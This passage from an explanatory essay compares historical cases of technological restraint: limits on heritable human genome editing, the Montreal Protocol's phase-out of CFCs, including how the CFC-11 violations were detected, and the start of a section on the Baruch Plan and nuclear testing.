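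In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also confirmed that a third edited child had been born from a second pregnancy. The charge was illegal medical practice because China had no criminal law on embryo editing, only guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws and easier to amend. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

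### Why scientists split over a moratorium

Days after learning that a scientist had ignored the 2015 conditions, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said that the risks of clinical trials were still too great. In the same statement, they said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

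In March 2019, 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries went further and called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) describes this as a departure from the statements of both summits. The signatories included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, as well as Berg. Under their proposal, each country would bar attempts to create edited babies, perhaps for five years, while governments worked out an international framework. WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* reports that the ban would not be permanent or apply to basic research. In the same report, Eric Lander, who headed the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, said that starting with a moratorium "brings an important clarity to the thing".

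Doudna declined to sign, preferring strict regulation. In remarks collected in KFF Health News' *Call for world-wide moratorium on gene-edited babies exposes ethical divide*, she opposed implanting edited embryos for the time being, but said it was "a bit late to be calling for a moratorium" and that there were probably better ways to stop rogue scientists. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* notes that Baltimore was also missing from the list, which put the two leaders of the 1974 halt on different sides. In *CRISPR's unwanted anniversary*, an editorial in *Science* a year after the births, Doudna wrote that moratoria were "no longer strong enough".

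Doudna was probably right that the word alone would not have stopped He Jiankui, who knew what the summits had said and went ahead in secret. But a clearer rule might have helped the people around him. Several American scientists learned of the plan beforehand and did not alert the authorities. Deciding to report a colleague is easier when he is breaking a plain rule than when he may think he has met a list of conditions.

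The same month, a World Health Organization committee proposed a more practical measure, an international registry of human gene-editing studies, according to The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing*. Journals would refuse to publish unregistered work, and funders would require grantees to register. The registry would have given outsiders some means of checking compliance, but only by scientists who needed grants or publications.

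Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that neither a moratorium nor traditional law is likely to achieve its aims. They propose building agreement among the scientists and clinicians who do the work, backed by existing indirect controls. Patent licences are one such control, and the Broad Institute's written licences for its CRISPR technologies prohibit any use for human germline modification.

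No international body turned the 2019 proposal into a binding rule, but *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a later article by an ethicist who wants looser limits, treats it as an actual five-year moratorium that was about to expire. A time limit lets people argue after that date that the restraint is over, whether or not the conditions for lifting it have been met.

### What the law says

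National laws are stronger than the scientists' statements, and many are older. In 1990, Germany made it a crime to alter human germline cells. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reports a survey, made before the 2015 appeals, of fourteen countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells, thirteen of which prohibited germline modification. The first binding limits came decades before anyone could edit a human embryo with any precision, when the harm was still a conjecture and there was no industry to object.

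The fullest count comes from Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, who surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* gives the breakdown for those 96:

| Policy | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
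|---|---|---|
| Explicitly permits | 0 | 11 |
| Prohibits | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear or silent | 21 | 62 |

The Center campaigns against heritable editing, and some of its staff worked on the survey. When a critic questioned the count, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that they had classified the documents by their wording and had not tried to predict how courts might apply them. The category "prohibits" covers both criminal laws and guidelines with weak penalties. Still, the contrast between the two columns is too large for these problems to explain. Governments broadly agree about pregnancies, while most have no clear policy on embryo research.

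Japan has since moved from guidelines to criminal law. In July 2026 its parliament banned implanting edited embryos in humans or animals. Violators face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that basic research remains legal, but that researchers must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting. The law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, a technique that could one day supply embryos in large numbers.

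The United States has no such statute. Instead, for about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to the annual spending bill that bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any study that involves a pregnancy with edited embryos. Nobody can legally run such a trial without the FDA, so the rider effectively bans it. Privately funded laboratory work can continue. Congress has to renew the rider every year, so opponents could end the ban by keeping the rider out of a single spending bill.

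### Companies, and a call for ten more years

Until 2025 the people most likely to break the restraint were individual scientists. Since then several companies that aim to edit embryos have become publicly known. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian firm then about 18 months old, was raising money to develop the technology. In August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it would try to create edited babies. Tie told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". A third company, Preventive, says it will find out whether editing can safely correct severe genetic conditions. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

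Tie's company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 over what she called a "co-founder conflict". She then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. In September 2026 the firm was testing its methods on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

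These companies have tried to change the rules and to find ways around them. Manhattan Genomics lobbied to revise the US rider. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal bar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

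In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. According to ISCT (2025), one of the societies, they did so because nobody has shown heritable editing to be safe, few patients need it while other therapies are advancing quickly, and there is no global ethical consensus. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes enforcing the halt by strengthening national bans, denying funding and academic credit to anyone who does unsanctioned work, and restricting access to equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

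After reports about the companies, the three organisations repeated the call in November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. Hunt is the Alliance's chief executive.

The Alliance has a stake in the halt, as it did when Lanphier chaired it. Its more than 400 members include companies that sell or develop the somatic treatments that embryo editing might one day replace, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt them all. Its arguments may still be right, but its members lose nothing by the halt. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked for a stop to experiments they wanted to do themselves, which is better evidence that they believed in the danger.

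The restraint also shows signs of weakening among scientists. A 2026 column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who think the field should be more open to editing embryos but are too timid to say so in public. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson asked for standards backed by credible international oversight before the technology reaches clinics, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), but such oversight does not exist eleven years after the first summit.

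### How well it has held

Compliance appears excellent, with one known violator, He Jiankui, and three known children with edited genomes. His case came to light because he wanted recognition. A private fertility clinic could edit an embryo without leaving any outward sign, and the parents would have good reason to keep quiet. Three is therefore a minimum, though the true number is probably not much higher, because few people have the skills to edit embryos.

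The restraint has lasted eleven years since the 2015 appeals, and much longer in countries such as Germany. Nobody yet knows how much harm it has prevented. No independent team has published a study of the three children's health. The main concern is for their descendants, who have not been born yet.

Little has been lost by forgoing germline editing as a treatment, because embryo screening is such a good substitute. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can have several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant a healthy one. This fails only if every embryo will inherit the disease. A recessive disorder requires two faulty copies of a gene, so both parents would need to have two. A dominant disorder requires only one faulty copy, so it is enough for one parent to have two. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, put the number of US births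 to such couples at fewer than a dozen a year. The need is greater elsewhere. The American and British academies estimated in 2020 that there might be up to 200 couples in India who would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all carry sickle cell mutations.

### Restraint or lack of demand?

Most clinics would probably have left embryo editing alone even if it had been legal everywhere, because it had few potential patients, a high risk of error and a proven alternative. In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the National Academies found it "difficult to envision" a test that could show before implantation that every cell of an embryo carried the right edit. A doctor who went ahead anyway would risk harming the child and ruining their own career.

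But the law has probably contributed to the restraint too, and a related technique gives an idea of how much. In mitochondrial replacement, a clinic moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit the mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. Few families need it, and daughters pass the change on. Britain legalised it in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births in 2025. The US rider now blocks it. In 2015 a New York doctor prepared an embryo this way in the United States but transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, out of reach of American regulators, and the child was born in 2016. So even a rare need is enough to bring a heritable technique into use where the law allows it, and strict rules in one country can move part of the work abroad. The comparison is imperfect because British regulators had years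 of reassuring laboratory evidence before they licensed mitochondrial replacement, and embryo editing has nothing similar.

The circumstances that made restraint easy are changing. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in human embryos. This avoids the chromosome damage that ordinary CRISPR cuts can cause (Moran, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). The embryos were never meant for pregnancy (Gefen, 2026, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*). Mosaicism remains a problem, but a biologist who has worked on it told Undark that a well-funded company could probably solve it for particular conditions within a few years.

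Medical demand for germline editing may also grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated with somatic editing can still pass on their mutations. If more people with two faulty copies of a gene live long, healthy lives, more of them will have children together, and screening cannot help those couples.

Demand for enhancement could be far larger, and screening is a weaker substitute for editing there because it can only choose among variants the parents already have. Berry told the Berkeley audience that germline modification has hardly any medical use and that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Editing may never deliver that, since intelligence depends on very many genes and on upbringing. Companies could still sell editing to parents long before anyone could show that it didn't work.

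## Was the ozone treaty a response to harm or to a prediction?

The treaty was a response to both, at different times. The first limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, were based on a calculation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after British scientists had found a hole in the layer but before anyone had established its cause. They agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, when they had proof that CFCs were responsible. Unlike embryo editing, which few people had a reason to do, CFCs were already used in refrigerators and spray cans throughout the rich world when the first warning came.

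### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and are barely toxic. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had promoted leaded petrol, developed them in 1928 to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards.

CFCs are dangerous because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and rain does not wash them out, so they drift up over several years into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the same light breaks the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

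1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a loose oxygen atom. The two reactions turn the ozone molecule and the loose atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen (O₂) and leave the chlorine atom free to start again. This catalytic cycle stops only when the chlorine becomes part of a less reactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which eventually sinks and rains out. By then, one chlorine atom may have destroyed tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

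The cycle runs differently over Antarctica because the weak spring sunlight produces few loose oxygen atoms. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) join together, and sunlight splits the pair to release both chlorine atoms. Certain clouds, which form only in extreme cold, speed this up by turning less reactive chlorine compounds back into reactive ones. The polar vortex, a ring of wind around the continent, traps the cold air that these clouds need (NOAA, 2026).

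The two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, stay in the air for about 50 and 100 years on average. A government that waited for damage before acting would therefore face decades of further damage from gas already in the air.

### Acting on a calculation

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the two-step mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974. They had no evidence of ozone loss. Ground stations recorded natural ups and downs but no clear sign of depletion, according to *Today is World Ozone Day* (2026), an interview published by CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. James Lovelock, the British scientist who had first measured CFC-11 over the Atlantic, had written in 1973 that the gas posed no conceivable hazard.

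In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory. It estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range of 2% to 20%. But it advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. By then many Americans had already stopped buying CFC sprays, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson had stopped making them in 1975.

US regulators issued a ban on nearly all CFC sprays in March 1978, and it took effect that December. Sweden had announced a ban that January, and Canada and Norway also adopted one. The European Community, home to several large producers, adopted only a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity. All these limits were based on a prediction that was still unproven. Scientists had detected CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which confirmed parts of the mechanism, but nobody had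 measured its effect on ozone.

Restraint cost little because spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to replace. Hydrocarbon propellants were less expensive, and many products worked just as well with a pump or a roll-on applicator. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and solvents, which the bans did not cover. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then rose as these other uses grew, and by the mid-1980s it was close to its earlier peak.

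Meanwhile, the case for further restrictions weakened. The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, but dropped to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists revised their measurements of reaction rates. The Reagan administration shelved a plan to restrict other uses, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes. If nothing more had happened, people might now remember the aerosol bans as a response to a false alarm.

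A 1977 law, which Congress passed in response to the first alarm, still required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and so endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so and won a timetable for a decision. American producers then might face strict rules at home while their foreign rivals had none, which gave them a reason to want a treaty.

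### The hole, and a treaty that set it aside

On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but did not limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted other countries to ban CFC aerosols as they had, while the European Community had wanted a cap on production capacity like its own. The two sides agreed to keep negotiating.

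Eight weeks later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. In the 1960s the October average had been about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground level. By 1984 it was below 200. A Japanese researcher, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported unusually low readings from another Antarctic station. NASA's satellite data then showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

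Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. Models had projected a slow decline in ozone, mostly at around 40 kilometres up, but the hole opened within about a decade at less than half that height. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others proposed that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below or that the solar cycle had produced extra nitrogen compounds. The hole was strong evidence that something was wrong, but also evidence against the models.

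Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates decided not to consider the ozone hole because its cause was uncertain. They relied on a 1986 international assessment and on comparisons of models, which consistently projected that continued growth in CFC use would cause serious ozone loss in the long run. He regarded the treaty as an agreement to pay real costs to avoid dangers that were still theoretical.

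In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin doubts that people could ignore the hole so easily. She argues that it made precaution persuasive even though it had no official role in the talks. This is plausible, since countries had the same kind of model at Vienna two years earlier and did not agree on limits. But other things had changed too. CFC use was growing again, American companies had dropped their opposition to any limit in 1986, and the EPA had to follow its court timetable. The hole probably helped, but it's hard to say that the treaty would have failed without it.

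Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. It also froze consumption of three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply.

While the delegates were meeting, a converted spy plane was flying from southern Chile into the hole. Its instruments showed that wherever chlorine monoxide rose sharply, ozone fell. The scientists announced their first results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

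### From half to zero

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA's Robert Watson, published a reanalysis of the world's ozone records. The panel concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe. The models had not predicted losses that large for those years.

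DuPont changed its position nine days after the panel reported. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had rejected three senators' request to stop making CFCs, saying that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase them out. It had promised in the mid-1970s to stop if science showed a serious danger, and it is fair to say it kept that promise once the evidence was overwhelming. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), point to a commercial motive as well: DuPont was well placed to sell more expensive replacements, but only if regulation removed the cheaper CFCs from the market. Both motives may have played a part, but the scientific evidence better explains the timing, because DuPont had been able to see the commercial advantage for some time.

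Governments met in London in June 1990 and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000 in developed countries. New measurements then showed ozone losses over the middle latitudes in spring and summer as well as winter, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 governments moved the deadline to the start of 1996. They also extended the controls to more chemicals, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many companies were using as a temporary replacement for CFCs.

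The evidence stage differs for the ozone layer and for people:

| Decision | What was known about ozone | Stage for the ozone layer | Stage for human health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol bans, from 1978 | A mechanism, partly confirmed; no measured loss | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | The same, with a smaller predicted loss | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | A measured hole, cause in dispute | Precursor | Precursor |
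| London, June 1990 | Chlorine shown to cause the hole; losses in the north | Injury | Precursor |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Losses in spring and summer too | Injury | Precursor |

The three dates used for leaded petrol show a similar pattern for ozone. The first credible warning came in 1974 and the first clear measurement of ozone loss in 1985. The first binding national limits came before that measurement, and the first binding international limit came after it.

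### Damage to the layer and damage to people

The negotiators at Montreal, London and Copenhagen had no count of people made ill by ozone loss, and there is still no reliable one. Extra ultraviolet light causes skin cancers and cataracts, but these take decades to develop. Skin cancer rates also depend heavily on sunbathing, travel, clothing and how thoroughly doctors check for it. The closest to a count is probably a study by Chilean researchers in Punta Arenas, a city sometimes under the edge of the ozone hole. They found that skin cancer became about 50% more common there between the late 1980s and 2000, but the study covered fewer than 200 cases and was published a decade after the Copenhagen meeting.

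The evidence of harm to other living things was somewhat better. In February 1992 Raymond Smith and colleagues reported in *Science* that plankton under the ozone hole were growing at least 6% to 12% less than plankton outside it.

The treaty was therefore a reaction to harm only if a thinner ozone layer counts as the harm. If the harm is cancer, the whole regime, including the phase-out, was anticipatory. Governments acted on a physical measurement because the link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer was already well established. They did not need to wait until people became ill, as American regulators in effect had done with leaded petrol.

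### Why it worked

The treaty now covers every country, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Several features of the industry and the treaty made this easier.

The CFC industry was small and concentrated. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of other chemical companies made most of the rest. Governments could negotiate with these companies and monitor their factories. The companies could also make many of the replacements, so a ban did not threaten to put them out of business.

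Substitutes turned out to be better than expected. In 1987 nobody had a full replacement for CFCs in car air conditioners or electronics factories, but a deadline gave engineers a reason to look for one. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on ways to make circuit boards without CFC solvents and saved about $4 million, mostly on solvent it no longer had to buy or dispose of. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, replaced CFCs in most cooling equipment. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed a further amendment at Kigali in 2016 to reduce them.

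The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs after others stopped would have had a shrinking market. This removed most of the incentive to defect for countries that traded heavily with the West.

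China and India, whose large populations were only beginning to buy refrigerators, stayed out of the treaty at first. They joined after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes in developing countries. An executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies, the World Bank or individual donor countries carry out its projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

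Finally, the members had planned for revisions. The protocol requires them to review the evidence at least every four years, and a large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without waiting for each country to ratify the change. The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines at first had no such procedure. The ozone assessments continue today. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes the latest, prepared for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme. The full report is due at the end of the year.

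### Diplomacy, expertise or self-interest?

Scholars agree on most of this list but not on which part mattered most. Benedick gives much of the credit to diplomacy. In his account, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, pushed reluctant governments towards a deal, American diplomats built support abroad, and scientists worked closely with the negotiators. Benedick was defending his own work, but he took part in the negotiations, and his account explains how a proposal for deep cuts survived opposition from both the European Community and members of Reagan's cabinet.

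Edward Parson thinks this account puts too much weight on the bargaining. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argues that expert assessments mattered in two ways. The 1986 scientific assessment ended a decade of quarrels over individual studies by giving governments a shared account of the risk. After Montreal, panels of engineers from the companies that used CFCs worked out which uses could end and how soon. They kept finding that faster cuts were possible, partly because members were solving the problems in their own factories at the same time. This explains better than Benedick's account why the limits grew so much stricter after the treaty was negotiated.

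Scott Barrett and Cass Sunstein emphasise national self-interest. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) uses EPA estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. On the same estimates, the United States would have gained even if it had made the cuts alone, with benefits of about $1,363 billion for the same cost. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), adds that because of the trade limits, once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too.

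The benefits exceed the costs by so much that the exact figures hardly matter, but the figures do depend on the EPA's choices, especially the value it put on each life and its decision to count skin cancer deaths avoided far into the future. A 1997 global study for the Canadian government left deaths out of its monetary total and found a narrower gap, with benefits of about $459 billion and costs of $235 billion.

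Self-interest explains the American position in 1987 better than it explains the treaty's timing. Britons and Germans were also at risk of skin cancer, but their governments resisted deep cuts until the last months of the talks. The benefits the EPA estimated were also predictions, from the same atmospheric models that the experts Parson describes had spent years arguing about. A government cannot act on a favourable cost-benefit estimate until it believes the science behind it, so Parson's explanation seems to come first. Barrett's account of the trade limits best explains why nearly every other country then joined.

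### What the treaty achieved

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals was never limited and grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had 17% less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67% less. Severe polar losses lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed in the 2050s, and by 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

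This is an upper bound on what the treaty achieved, because it assumes that nobody would have done anything for 80 years. Some countries had already banned aerosols, and on Sunstein's figures the United States had good reason to go further by itself. A 2015 study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues depends less on such assumptions because it stayed closer to the present. They estimated that without the protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and the cold winter of 2011 would have opened a deep hole over the Arctic.

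The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their policies. Its executive summary, in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), credits the Montreal Protocol for the continuing decline of ozone-depleting chemicals.

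The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex caused most of the difference. Even so, NOAA reports Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with ozone-depleting chemicals at their 2000 levels. The Ozone Secretariat also points out that the thinning inside the hole was less severe than in the early 2000s.

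Recovery may also take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that emissions from industry are now delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock leaks and spacecraft debris together could delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s. Governments discussed controlled feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

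### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

Compliance has been very good but never perfect. Smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the mid-1990s. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its last CFC plants only after foreign donors paid for the closures. The worst known breach came after the 2010 deadline for all countries to stop making CFC-11 for ordinary uses.

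In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for years, but those leaks should shrink with time. The simplest explanation was that someone was making new CFC-11, which had raised annual emissions by about 13,000 tonnes. Readings from a mountain in Hawaii suggested that the new gas came from eastern Asia, because CFC-11 arrived with other industrial gases from that region.

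That was too vague to justify accusing anyone. Within weeks, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. Matthew Rigby and colleagues then narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They took frequent readings from island stations in South Korea and Japan and used weather models to trace each polluted batch of air back over the land it had crossed. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

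China inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level, soon enough that the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly. Official reports would not have revealed the breach, because the producers were hiding it from their own government. Scientists could detect it without relying on anyone's honesty by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. These measurements took about six years to lead to the factories, and they worked as well as they did because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind.

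Many other regions have no such station. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed adding some, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade. Scientists also still have to explain why the amount of HFC-23 in the air doesn't match what countries report. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that the protocol now controls. The members agreed to encourage countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

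## Why did limits on nuclear testing come only after fallout and crisis?

The nuclear powers agreed to limit testing only when their leaders were frightened enough to want a limit and could verify compliance from outside each other's territory. Neither condition held in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to prevent an arms race. By 1963, fallout had sickened islanders and fishermen, scientists had measured it in children's teeth, and a crisis over Cuba had brought the superpowers close to war. Even then, they banned only the tests that instruments abroad could reliably detect, and they continued testing underground for decades.

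### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer finished a plan for the US State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They assumed that inspectors could not stop a country from making bombs if it ran its own uranium mines and processing plants, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own the mines and do all the dangerous work itself. The agency would spread its plants over several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

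Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations that June, made it tougher. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, and swift punishment for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union (U.S. Department of Energy, *international control*). Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, that the veto stay, and that each country punish its own violators. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan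 could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council (the cables between Stalin and his diplomats are in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

Baruch focused the dispute on the veto, but his critics pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power started building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, whatever the Security Council did. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and describe more serious obstacles. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Another obstacle was that any inspection scheme thorough enough to reassure Washington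 would also have revealed the Soviet plants' locations to American bombers.

Neither government much wanted a deal, either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and few looked more than a decade ahead. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. This is probably the best single explanation for the failure to reach a deal, because a fairer sequence of steps would not have changed Stalin's mind.

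People already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki how dangerous atomic bombs were, but the arms race that the plan was meant to prevent was still a prediction. It soon came true. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the combined US and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

A much smaller attempt at restraint had already backfired. In the spring of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. Some refused, though several journals later agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the American literature, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government to act, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology.

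### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. Planners had expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT. It yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The fireball touched the ground and sucked up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash.

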